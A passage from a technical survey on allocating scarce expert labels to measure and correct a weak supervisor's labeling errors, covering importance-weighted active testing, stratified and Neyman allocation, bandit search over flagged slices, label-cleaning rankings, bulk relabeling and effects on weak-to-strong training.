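At a 95% chance of error, importance weighting favors the item by more than four to one, while stratified sampling does not favor it. Each rule is right for its own estimate. In stratified sampling, the team sets the number of labels for the slice, so only the slice's error rate is uncertain, and a rate near 95% takes few labels to establish.

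With LURE, the number of draws that land in the slice is random. Even if every weak label in the slice is wrong, the estimate varies with that number, because each draw from the slice adds an error and most other draws add nothing. Drawing from the slice more often makes the number steadier and reduces how much each of these draws affects the estimate.

If the flagged slice in the running example had a 95% error rate, the $\sqrt p$ rule would send about 326 of the 1,000 labels there, and the standard error would be 0.83 points. Stratified sampling would send 100 there and have a standard error of 0.69 points.

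### Estimating only what the predictions get wrong

The extra variance comes from estimating something the team already mostly knows. If the surrogate predicts that 95% of the weak labels in a slice are wrong, the team needs gold labels only to estimate how far off that prediction is.

Active statistical inference works this way. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, write the estimate of an average as

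$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left( f_i + (e_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right).$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the weak label is wrong, $f_i$ is the predicted probability that it is wrong, $\pi_i$ is the sampling probability, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if an expert labels the item and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the average prediction and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors. The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are bad. If the surrogate predicted error rates of 20% in the flagged slice and 5% elsewhere, the average prediction would be 6.5%. The expert labels in the slice would show 20 points more errors than predicted, on average, and since the slice is a tenth of the dataset, the estimate would rise by two points to 8.5%.

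The best sampling probability is now proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. If the predictions are right, that size is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the same as in Neyman allocation, so the disagreement at 95% disappears.

In the running example, suppose the surrogate correctly predicts an error rate of 40% in the slice and 5% elsewhere, but provides no further information about single items. The possible designs then compare as follows.

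| Estimate | Items drawn in proportion to | Expected labels in the slice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nothing (uniform draws) | 100 | 0.88 points |
| LURE | $p$ | 471 | 0.88 points |
| LURE | $\sqrt p$ | 239 | 0.79 points |
| Predictions plus correction | nothing (uniform draws) | 100 | 0.82 points |
| Predictions plus correction | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 200 | 0.78 points |
| Two strata, Neyman allocation | | 200 | 0.78 points |

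The most elaborate item-level design performs only as well as two strata with a sensible split, because the surrogate here adds no information beyond the strata. Item-level methods can do better only if the surrogate's predictions distinguish between items within a stratum, and even then a team could capture much of that information by adding a few strata.

Active statistical inference also fixes only the expected number of labels, so a team aiming for 1,000 would often need 30 more or fewer.

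#### Keeping the number of labels fixed

Prediction-Powered Active Testing combines this kind of correction with LURE, which uses exactly $M$ labels. It needs a proxy, a model that guesses the correct label of every item. Let $\tilde\ell_i$ be 1 where the proxy disagrees with the weak label and 0 where it agrees, and let $\tilde R$ be the average of $\tilde\ell_i$ over the dataset, which the team can calculate without any gold labels. The method replaces each loss with

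$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

and applies the LURE weights as before. The subtracted amounts average to zero over the dataset, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Statisticians call this a control variate. With the best $\lambda$ and the same selection probabilities, the variance falls by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve it.

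The best $\lambda$ is unknown, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest 1 for a strong proxy and 0.5 as a cautious choice. If the proxy losses vary about as much as the true ones, a $\lambda$ of 1 helps when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 helps when $\rho$ exceeds 0.25. The team can also estimate $\lambda$ from the gold labels as they arrive, but this introduces a bias that shrinks as the labels accumulate.

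The selection probabilities have to change along with the losses. Suppose the proxy in the four-item example catches the error in item 1 but misses the one in item 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted losses are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25, which still average 0.5. For a uniform draw, the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.43. But with the surrogate's original probabilities, it rises from 0.68 to 0.90, because item 4 now has a larger loss and is still unlikely to be drawn. The method therefore draws items according to the expected size of the adjusted loss.

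Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Its median squared error was lower than that of both random sampling and LURE in nearly every case. On both image datasets, random sampling also did better than LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The method's confidence intervals, which rely on a large-sample approximation, reached their 90% coverage target in the tests shown. The comparison did not include stratified sampling.

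Stratified prediction-powered inference makes the correction separately in each stratum and allows a different $\lambda$ in each. This helps when a surrogate is reliable on most topics but useless on one, because the team can limit its use of the predictions to the topics where they are reliable. The comparison with complete human labels showed that stratifying gains little if the strata come from the same scores as the predictions.

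### Letting the surrogate fill in the rest

A bolder approach is to base the estimate on the surrogate's predictions alone. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) trains the surrogate on the gold labels, uses it to predict the loss on every item, and reports the average prediction. The gold labels have no weights and affect the estimate only through training.

An active surrogate estimator avoids some weaknesses of LURE. A LURE weight depends on the surrogate at the moment of the draw, so a badly judged early draw keeps its large weight even after the surrogate has improved. LURE also requires random selection, whereas an active surrogate estimator can take the item that looks most useful, roughly one where more labels would change the surrogate's predictions and where the loss is likely to matter. Kossen and colleagues report that active surrogate estimators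 consistently outperform LURE on image classifiers.

The method does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts 40% errors in the flagged slice and 3% elsewhere, but the true rate outside the slice is 5%. The estimate is 6.7%. If the items that look most useful to label are all in the slice, the experts could label 1,000 of them and the estimate would still be too low. Active statistical inference would start from the same 6.7%, but its random checks outside the slice would add the missing 1.8 points on average.

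This is a serious drawback for a weak supervisor, because models often make the same mistakes. A surrogate that shares the supervisor's errors will fail to predict them, so the estimate will overstate the supervisor's performance. Active surrogate estimators seem better suited to very small budgets, where random variation is a bigger problem than bias. In tests by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, these estimators sometimes had the lowest error with few labels, but lost that lead as more labels were added.

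### When the surrogate is poor

The easiest surrogate to use is the weak supervisor's own confidence, but it misses the supervisor's confident errors. In *Active Testing*, this choice did worse than random sampling for an image classifier trained on 250 pictures of clothing. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. It made different mistakes from the classifier, though it wasn't noticeably more accurate.

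Variety also helped in larger tests, where five copies of a network with different random starts made a better surrogate than one bigger network. With such ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Robust sampling protects against scores that turn out to be bad. The version by Li and colleagues starts from the active probabilities $\pi_i$ and moves them toward uniform ones, $u$, along the path

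$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\,u^{\,\rho},$$

where $\rho$ now runs from 0 (fully active) to 1 (uniform). Halfway along, an item that was nine times as likely as another is only three times as likely. The method uses some early labels to estimate how large the prediction errors are, and then picks the $\rho$ with the lowest variance under the worst plausible mistake in those estimates. In large samples, and with good enough estimates of the prediction errors, the result is no less precise than either active or uniform sampling.

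In a test on a survey about the 2020 US election, standard active sampling was much noisier than uniform sampling when it had few labels to learn from about where the predictions failed. Robust sampling did at least as well as both, and moved away from uniform sampling as the early batch of labels grew. Results were similar in three text-annotation tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence. Those confidence scores were often too high, which gave some items a tiny chance of selection and therefore a very large weight.

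The safeguard depends on how large a mistake the team allows for, and Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice can make the sampling probabilities too close to uniform or too far from it. A guarantee of doing no worse than uniform sampling is also weak, since proportional sampling within score strata usually did better than the robust method in the comparison with complete human labels.

### Results for language models

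Retraining a large language model as the surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead gave the surrogate a few labeled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They evaluated Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification datasets, using up to 400 labels. LURE lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% across all settings, compared with random sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model. Active surrogate estimators did worse than LURE in most of these tests, as expected, because a surrogate that never changes always gives the same estimate.

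One reason the 32% is hard to apply to a weak supervisor is that Berrada and colleagues measured logarithmic loss. This loss has no upper limit and can be huge when a model is confidently wrong, so a few items can account for much of the total. A yes-or-no error never counts for more than 1, so choosing the right items helps less.

The other is the median squared error, which *Active Testing* and the work by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also use. The median ignores rare, very large errors, which are the main danger with importance weights. In the four-item example, the surrogate's probabilities give a median squared error of 0.02, while a uniform draw always gives 0.25, so active testing looks twelve times better by that measure. But its mean squared error is 0.46, nearly twice that of the uniform draw.

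Active testing can fail when experts mislabel items. On a set of movie-review sentences, the larger surrogate did poorly at evaluating a model of its own size. Berrada and colleagues looked at that model's 45 highest-loss sentences and found that 75% had the wrong gold label. Both models were confident about the right answer, so the mislabeled sentences were unlikely to be selected, and when one was, its large loss also got a large weight. The problem went away when they removed 136 high-loss sentences.

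The same thing can happen with a simple error rate. If an expert wrongly rejects a correct weak label on an item with a tenth of the average selection probability, that one mistake raises the estimate by a percentage point in a sample of 1,000. Errors found on items where the surrogate predicted a low risk of error are therefore most worth sending to a second expert, mixed with undisputed items to avoid bias.

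Berrada and colleagues also tried to estimate the likely size of the estimate's error from a single run. They resampled the weighted losses to build nominal 95% intervals for the mean squared error. The paper gives the coverage of these intervals as 88% in one place and as about 94% in another, the latter for most runs with at least 100 labels. The resampling treats the draws as independent, but they are not, so there is no proof that it works in general.

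#### A 23% saving without importance weights

In their 2026 paper on approximate Neyman allocation, Liu and colleagues found that LURE did not beat uniform sampling for models that write free-form answers. They tried two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, one based on words and one on meaning, and both failed on all four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because a smaller model is often confident about questions that the larger model gets wrong, and those questions then get a low probability of being selected and a large weight. They evaluated the estimates by mean squared error, which does not discount the large errors that such weights can cause.

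They went back to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five strata by how much the meanings of the answers vary. It then gives each stratum labels in proportion to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the stratum and $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. To reach the same precision as uniform sampling, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer expert labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. On one benchmark this meant 144 labels instead of 200, and on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22 instead of 30.

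The square root in the formula is at most 0.5, so no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to get a label as any other. Even with this limit, in a test on one benchmark, the method's average squared error was 84% of uniform sampling's, compared with 91% for proportional sampling in the same strata. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since with 100 labels the method appeared to beat the theoretically best split, which suggests that chance accounts for differences of a few points.

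#### Savings from predictions and savings from selection

In other papers, larger savings often come more from the predictions than from the choice of items. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out how to divide money between a cheap weak rater and an expensive strong one. If the weak rater gives a well-calibrated probability $g$, their rule is to buy a strong rating with probability proportional to $\sqrt{g(1-g)}$, capped at 1. If the weak rater's error is too large compared with the natural variation in the strong ratings, the best policy is to buy strong ratings for every item.

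To estimate how often people would prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, the method needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone would have required. However, the strong rater in this test was a language model, and collecting strong ratings at a fixed random rate did almost as well as choosing the items. Choosing the items also added little on a question-answering dataset with human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that yes-or-no ratings limit the benefit. When the weak rater is right nearly everywhere, its error can't differ much from item to item, and selection depends on those differences.

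*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces a method that learns the relationship between uncertainty and sampling probability instead of assuming one. OPAL fits a smooth curve that minimizes the estimated variance for whatever quantity the team wants to know. In a test on chest X-rays, the quantity was an odds ratio comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients over and under 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the images, the estimate was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions as well as the sampling.

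The best choice of items depends heavily on what the team wants to estimate. If the team in the running example wants to estimate the difference between the slice's error rate and the rate elsewhere, it should send about 690 labels to the slice, instead of the 200 that are best for estimating the overall error rate.

#### Trying a method out first

A team that tests methods on past labels from a similar task should include proportional sampling within score strata, because several of the published comparisons omit it.

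The team should also check bias separately, because overall error can hide it. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, used active testing to estimate the accuracy of a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. The typical error stayed at about 3.5 percentage points for budgets from 10 to 100 labels, but from 60 labels onward the estimates were too high on average. The error stayed flat because the variance shrank as the bias grew. A significance test, on the other hand, will reject a method for a bias too small to matter if the experiment is repeated enough times. Zhu and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how much bias is acceptable and testing whether the method stays within that limit.

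## Which items should experts label to correct the most errors?

A gold label corrects the dataset only when it disagrees with the weak label. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the weak label on item $i$ is wrong, and $h_i$ the harm of leaving it wrong. The expected value of checking the item is then

$$v_i = p_i\,h_i.$$

If all errors do equal harm, the expected number of corrections is the sum of $p_i$ over the checked items, and the best choice is simply the items with the highest $p_i$. Random sampling gets only the average. Suppose the flagged slice in the running example consists of 5,000 items with a 70% chance of error and 5,000 with a 10% chance. A thousand random labels from the slice would correct about 400 errors, while a thousand from the riskier half would correct 700. (Labels chosen this way cannot measure overall accuracy.)

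Correcting errors and measuring the error rate require the most different allocations when nearly every weak label in a slice is wrong. If the flagged slice has a 95% error rate, Neyman allocation, which is designed for measurement, would put only 100 of the 1,000 labels there. For correction, the whole budget should go to the slice, because each label is still 95% likely to fix an error even after the slice is known to be bad.

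When some items take longer to check, the team should rank them by $p_i h_i / c_i$, where $c_i$ is the cost of a check. An item with a 15% chance of error that takes one minute is a better buy than one with a 40% chance that takes four. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove a related rule for a team that wants the lowest error rate among the unchecked items and also limits the share of checks that find nothing wrong. The best policy checks an item when

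$$p_i > \alpha + \beta c_i.$$

The threshold $\alpha$ rises when the limit on fruitless checks becomes tight, and $\beta$ is zero unless the budget is too small to check every item that passes $\alpha$.

The harm $h_i$ is harder to estimate than $p_i$. Systematic errors hurt the strong model more than random ones, so a slice with a 25% error rate and one recognizable kind of mistake could be worth labeling before a slice with 40% random errors. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) estimates this kind of value by grouping a model's failures into clusters, retraining the model on examples from some of them, and learning over several rounds which clusters improve robustness most. Few teams can retrain a strong model that often, so teams usually estimate $h_i$ by judgment.

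### Searching across slices

A team with several flagged slices doesn't know which has the highest correction yield. Each label it buys may correct an error, and also helps the team estimate the yield of the slice it came from. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Suppose one of ten large flagged slices has a 40% error rate, and the other nine are false alarms with the dataset's average error rate of 8.5%. Splitting 1,000 labels equally would correct about 117 errors, and putting them all in the bad slice would correct 400. A team that first tried 20 labels in each slice, then put the other 800 in the slice where it found the most errors, would correct about 343 if the trial identified the right slice, which it would about 94% of the time.

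Thompson sampling replaces the fixed trial with a gradual shift toward the slices where checking an item seems likely to prevent the most harm. For a slice where experts have found $w$ wrong weak labels and $r$ right ones, the team represents its uncertainty about the error rate with a Beta distribution with parameters $1+w$ and $1+r$. Before each new label, the team draws a random error rate from each slice's distribution, multiplies it by the harm of an error in that slice, and has an expert check an item from the slice with the largest product.

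For example, suppose slice A has shown 3 errors in 10 labels and slice B none in 2. If errors in both do equal harm, B's draw exceeds A's 33% of the time, so B still gets a third of the next labels. If B shows no errors in 20 labels, that chance falls to about 1%. TS-Neyman, the allocation method described earlier, makes similar random draws but favors slices with high variance, which are those with error rates near 50%, whereas a higher error rate is always better for correction.

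In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested Thompson sampling on a related search problem. They replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent in 70 airline scenarios under different selection rules. They weighted each failure from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action, and compared each rule's results with those of an oracle that knew every outcome in advance.

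| Rule | Share of the oracle's total, 50 trials | Share of the oracle's total, 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 37.0% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Highest failure rate times impact | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% |

Uniform allocation used a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed, while Thompson sampling with scenario features used under 3%. But at 50 trials, a simpler rule did nearly as well. It multiplied the observed failure rate by the known impact and chose at random one time in ten. Thompson sampling's random draws from a distribution became clearly useful only at 300 trials. At 700 trials, all the adaptive rules found nearly all the failures.

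These figures probably overstate how much adaptive search would help with label correction. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could rerun a scenario after it failed, whereas an expert checks each item once and the team has to rely on similar items containing similar errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which probed meeting assistants with questions about transcripts, adaptive search had a smaller advantage, finding 2.5 times as many failures as random probing.

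#### When to leave a slice

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used a bandit algorithm to search for a model's confident errors. In one test, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colors, so that it labeled white dogs as cats. Their method grouped the images labeled "cat" by appearance and the classifier's confidence, then used the results of earlier checks to choose which group to check next. It checked few white cats and many brown dogs, and it checked all of a small group of white chihuahuas early on.

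The method gives old results less weight as a group's unchecked items run out. A result recorded when the group had 200 unchecked items counts half as much once only 100 are left. On three of four datasets, this rule fell short of always choosing the best group by a smaller margin than its rivals did. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no such method can beat blind search if errors are spread evenly across the groups.

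Whether a slice's yield declines depends on how the team picks items within it. If the team picks at random, the expected yield stays the same until the slice is empty. If it labels the likeliest errors first, the yield falls. Suppose a slice has 300 items with a 70% chance of error and 300 with a 10% chance, and another slice offers a steady 25%. A team that works down the ranking should switch to the other slice after 300 labels. If it watched only the average yield so far, it would never switch, because the average is still 40% after all 600 labels. Spending the second 300 labels on the first slice would correct 30 errors on average, compared with 75 on the other slice. The yield of the last 50 or so labels is a better guide to when to switch.

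A search can find many errors and still do no better than sorting items by the model's confidence. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) compares the number of errors found with the number implied by the model's own confidence. If a model is 70% confident on each of 100 items, we should expect about 30 errors, so a search that finds 30 has no advantage over sorting. Those 30 corrections are still worth having, but sorting would have taken less work.

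### Ranking single items

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, set out a loop that later work has adapted. They train a model on the flawed labels, using methods that discourage it from memorizing errors. They rank the items by how suspicious their labels look, and experts relabel each item at the top until one answer has a majority. Then they update the ranking and continue until the budget runs out. An item with a single existing label has the score

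$$\Phi_i = -\log q_i - H_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the existing label and $H_i$ is the entropy of its prediction, which is high when several labels seem plausible. Subtracting $H_i$ moves ambiguous items down the list, since experts may need many votes to settle them.

For yes-or-no labels the score simplifies to $(1-q_i)\log\frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$. This falls steadily as $q_i$ rises from 0 to 0.5, so ranking by $q_i$ alone, lowest first, would put the same items at the top of the list. That may be why Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term mattered less for chest X-rays, which had only two labels, than for photos, which had ten.

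The table compares the correction yields of ranked and random selection in two studies. The random yields for the photos are their error rates.

| Data | Random yield | Ranked yield |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, errors independent of the image (Bernhardt and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.975 |
| Photos, errors dependent on the image (Bernhardt and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics problems (Mirrokni and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.47 |
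| Ten-option exam questions (Mirrokni and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (Mirrokni and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science questions (Mirrokni and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The photo results are close to the maximum of 1, but they come from simulated errors in a task that models do well. On chest X-rays, with an error rate of about 13%, ranking needed a third as many annotations as random selection to reach 90% label accuracy.

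Mirrokni and colleagues' results are closer to weak supervision, because the errors were a language model's own wrong answers. A small text encoder and a simple classifier, trained only on the answers already checked, predicted which answers were wrong. Ranking improved the yield by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Even this gain may be overstated, because the experiment drew its answers with replacement. The 2,500 draws from 500 mathematics problems would have included each problem five times on average, so the classifier's predictions could partly reflect earlier verdicts on the same problems. When the language model rated its own answers, without any training on checked answers, the yield on the exam questions was no better than random.

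Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, studied the case where a team is still collecting labels and sets aside a fifth of its budget to recheck old ones. The annotator was wrong 30% of the time, on rechecks as well as on new items. By the later rounds, targeted rechecking had corrected 39% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits, compared with 11% for random rechecking. For small color photos, which are harder to classify, the figures were 17% and 12%. These figures are shares of all the wrong labels present, not yields per label, so they are not included in the table above.

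#### When software makes most of the corrections

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest savings from prioritized relabeling. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers checked 275 entries from one and 100 from the other, and found that about 42% of the translations in each were wrong. Brunello and colleagues then had a language model label every translation correct, incorrect or uncertain, and write a replacement for those it did not label correct. They simulated a perfect reviewer who checked the uncertain entries first, then the incorrect ones, then the correct ones.

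FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had seen 20% of its entries, and MALLS did after 5%. If the reviewer had gone through the original entries in random order, reaching the same accuracy would have required seeing 76% of them for either dataset.

Ranking alone cannot explain these results. FOLIO started at 57.5% accuracy, so even a reviewer who saw only wrong entries would have had to correct 32.5% of the dataset to reach 90%. MALLS started at 58% and would have needed corrections to 32%. The language model's rewrites must therefore have contributed at least 12 percentage points of the gain on FOLIO and 27 on MALLS. The reviewers used their time well, but much of the improvement came from changing labels in bulk.

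#### Errors that a ranking misses

A ranking based on a model's confidence can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured how often hate-speech classifiers made such errors when trained on human labels or on labels from two language models. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the classifiers' errors had a confidence above 0.90. With the language models' labels, the share was 11% to 39%.

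Ranking labels by how suspicious they look works worst where most labels are wrong. In a slice with a 95% error rate, a model trained on the weak labels learns to give the wrong answer, so the labels that look suspicious are the 5% that are right. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can be better than ranking in such conditions.

Rankings can also include rare but correct items among the suspected errors. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024), Khanal, Dai and colleagues gave half the images in a set of skin photos a wrong label. A standard method that treats labels the model fits easily as correct tended to discard the correct labels of rare conditions along with the wrong ones. Adding a measure of how much each item's training signal varied over time recovered some of those correct labels. Without such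 an adjustment, a team may use many of its gold labels to confirm unusual but correct items.

Sorting by a recorded category avoids these problems because it does not involve a trained model. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* audited document images and found that 31.3% of labels were wrong in the "letter" category and 1.5% in the "resume" category, compared with 10.5% overall. Randomly checking letters would therefore have found about three times as many errors per check as randomly checking the whole set. Random checks spread across all the categories, using perhaps a tenth of the budget, would be enough to reveal a difference that large and to show whether a more elaborate ranking does better.

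### Changing a whole slice at once

Correcting items one at a time can lower the dataset's error rate only slightly. The 330 corrections in the earlier example lower it from 8.5% to 8.17%, and even a perfect ranking would lower it only to 7.5%. A team that has confirmed a bad slice can instead use its gold labels to justify a change to all 10,000 items in that slice.

| Action on the flagged slice | Items left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
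|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 8,500 | 8.5% |
| Correct 1,000 random items | 100,000 | 8,100 | 8.1% |
| Drop the slice | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5.0% |
| Relabel it with an 85% accurate corrector | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6.0% |
| Flip every label | 100,000 | 10,500 | 10.5% |

#### Dropping the slice

Dropping a slice lowers the error rate whenever the slice has a higher error rate than the rest of the dataset. About 40 fresh random labels can confirm that it does when the difference is large. The corrector would have to be 95% accurate to lower the error rate as much. But dropping the slice removes 6,000 correct labels along with the 4,000 wrong ones, a loss the error rate doesn't measure, and the strong model then gets no examples of that kind. So the team also needs evidence that the strong model can perform well without those examples, either because the topic won't come up in use or because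 other items teach the same thing.

Brunello and colleagues raise the same concern about keeping only the entries that their language model accepted. Those entries were over 97% accurate but made up only about half of the data, and the other half probably contained most of the hard cases.

#### Relabeling with a corrector

A local corrector relabels only the items in one slice. It might be trained on the gold labels there, or it might be a language model given instructions about the specific mistake. It helps only if it is more accurate than the labels it replaces, which in the flagged slice means beating 60%. Outside the slice, where the weak labels are already 95% accurate, the same 85% accurate corrector would add errors, and applying it to the whole dataset would raise the error rate to 15%. Brunello and colleagues checked for this kind of harm by running their method on a third dataset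 whose translations were all correct, and found that it made as many as 5% of them wrong.

Testing a corrector can take few expert labels, because experts only need to check the labels it would change. Suppose it would change 4,500 of the 10,000 labels in the slice, making 3,500 wrong labels right and 1,000 right labels wrong. For yes-or-no labels, the changes help on balance if more than half of them are right, and here 78% are. If experts checked a random 50 of the proposed changes, they would find about 39 right, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%. The corrector must not have been trained on the expert labels used in this test.

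Confirming the slice and testing the corrector would take about 90 labels, leaving 910 for training. If the corrector reached 85%, it would correct a net 2,500 errors, about six times as many as 1,000 item-by-item checks in the slice. But if the slice is bad because its items are hard, 910 examples may not be enough for the corrector to reach 85%. Even if it did, the 1,500 remaining errors would be its own, so they would be likely to follow a pattern that the strong model can learn.

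A team can limit this risk by accepting new labels only where they look reliable. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), labeling agents recalculated the answers to 1,047 medical test questions. The project accepted a new answer only when a large majority of the agents' attempts agreed, which happened for 887 questions, and deferred the other 160 as hard cases. Of the accepted answers, 286 contradicted the original label. The attempts can share a mistake, so experts still need to check a sample of the accepted changes.

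*HyPAC* (2026) makes such a cutoff more rigorous. It divides items among annotation sources of different cost and quality, and sets the cutoffs using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the estimate itself. This keeps the error rate of the finished labels below a chosen limit with high probability. The same caution is appropriate for any bulk change, because an unlucky sample can mislead the team about thousands of items at once.

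#### Flipping the labels

Flipping yes-or-no labels turns an error rate of $p$ into $1-p$, so it helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong. In the running example, it would add 2,000 errors. In a slice with a 95% error rate, it would cut 9,500 errors to 500, and very little evidence would be enough to justify flipping. If 19 of 20 randomly sampled labels were wrong when checked against gold labels, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate would start at about 75%.

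The case for flipping is much weaker when the error rate is near 50%. If the true rate is 60%, the team would need around 150 expert labels for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 50%, and flipping would still leave 40% of the slice's labels wrong. When there are more than two possible labels, the team can't infer the right label from knowing that the existing one is wrong. It then needs a specific replacement, such as changing every "memo" in the slice to "letter", and evidence that the replacement is right more often than the existing label.

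Bulk changes also affect where the next gold label should go. After the 85% accurate corrector has run, a random check in the slice has a yield of 0.15, down from 0.40. That is still three times the yield elsewhere, and the team could raise it by first checking the items on which the corrector was least certain.

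## How much does correcting the labels improve the strong model?

Correcting 400 of the 100,000 weak labels makes the dataset 0.4 percentage points more accurate. The strong model might improve by more than that or not at all, because it reproduces some of the supervisor's errors but not others. Correcting an error helps the strong model only if it would otherwise have reproduced that error.

### Errors that reach the strong model

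Li and Cai work this out for a student that fits the closest linear function it can to its supervisor's labels. With squared loss, the student's average error is

$$R_{\text{student}} = A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2 .$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have with correct labels, $e$ is the supervisor's error, and $Pe$ is the part of $e$ the student can represent. The rest of $e$ has no effect on the student.

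In their example, $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's average squared error is 5, which splits into parts of size 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 3, lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6.

Suppose an expert could remove one part of the supervisor's error in the case where the student's error is 3. Removing the larger part would cut the supervisor's error from 5 to 1 but leave the student's error at 3. Removing the smaller part would cut the supervisor's error only to 4, but the student's error would fall to 2, the lowest it can reach.

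Correcting a label can even make the student less accurate. Suppose heavy regularization makes a student predict half the value of its labels. If the right value is 1 and the weak label is 2, the student predicts 1 when trained on the weak label but 0.5 when trained on the correct label.

These results assume squared loss and a linear student, and Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments, so it remains unclear how often a supervisor's accuracy and its value to a student diverge in practice. Li and Cai do prove that unlabeled data, however plentiful, is not always enough to determine which supervisor a student should learn from. Gold labels can determine this, but randomly chosen ones may miss a rare region. If a region contains one in every thousand items, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random labels will include none from it.

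A large pretrained model can represent almost any labeling error, so its limits rarely stop it from learning one. Whether it avoids learning the errors depends more on whether they are scattered enough to cancel out.

### When wrong labels outnumber the corrections

Suppose the flagged slice has 4,000 wrong labels, one on every sentence with a double negative and none elsewhere. A thousand random checks in the slice correct 400 of them. 90% of the labels on double negatives are still wrong, so a model that learns the most common label for that kind of sentence still learns the same wrong rule.

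If the errors are instead scattered evenly over the slice, the strong model can already average most of them out, so 400 corrections add little. The correction yield is 0.40 in both cases, and the strong model may hardly change in either.

The team can get more from the corrections by giving gold labels extra weight in training. With 400 gold labels and 3,600 wrong weak ones, the gold labels outweigh the wrong ones if each gold label has a weight above 9. If the experts checked only double negatives, they would correct 1,000 labels, and a weight above 3 would be enough. These thresholds are only rough, because training a real model involves more than counting votes. The team could also train on the weak labels first and then on the gold labels.

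### Mixing weak and gold labels

Mallen and Belrose tested that two-stage training in 2024. Their weak supervisor was Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and their strong model was Llama-3 with 8 billion. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of five benchmarks covering science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. A gold label cost one unit and a weak label cost a tenth of a unit.

The best labels to buy depended on the budget. With up to 64 units, buying only weak labels worked best, because there were too few labels of any kind to train the model properly. From 256 to 512 units, a mixture of weak and gold labels did best. From about 1,024 units, gold labels alone were enough, and buying weak labels wasted money.

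They also tried choosing the gold items by the strong model's uncertainty. After training the model on weak labels, they got gold labels for the items where its predicted probability was closest to one half. Averaged over three tasks, this gave 79% accuracy at a budget of 257 units, compared with 77% for random gold items. The standard deviations over three training runs were 1 and 2 points, so the ranges overlap. At 1,025 units, both methods reached 82%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt gave 84% at that budget.

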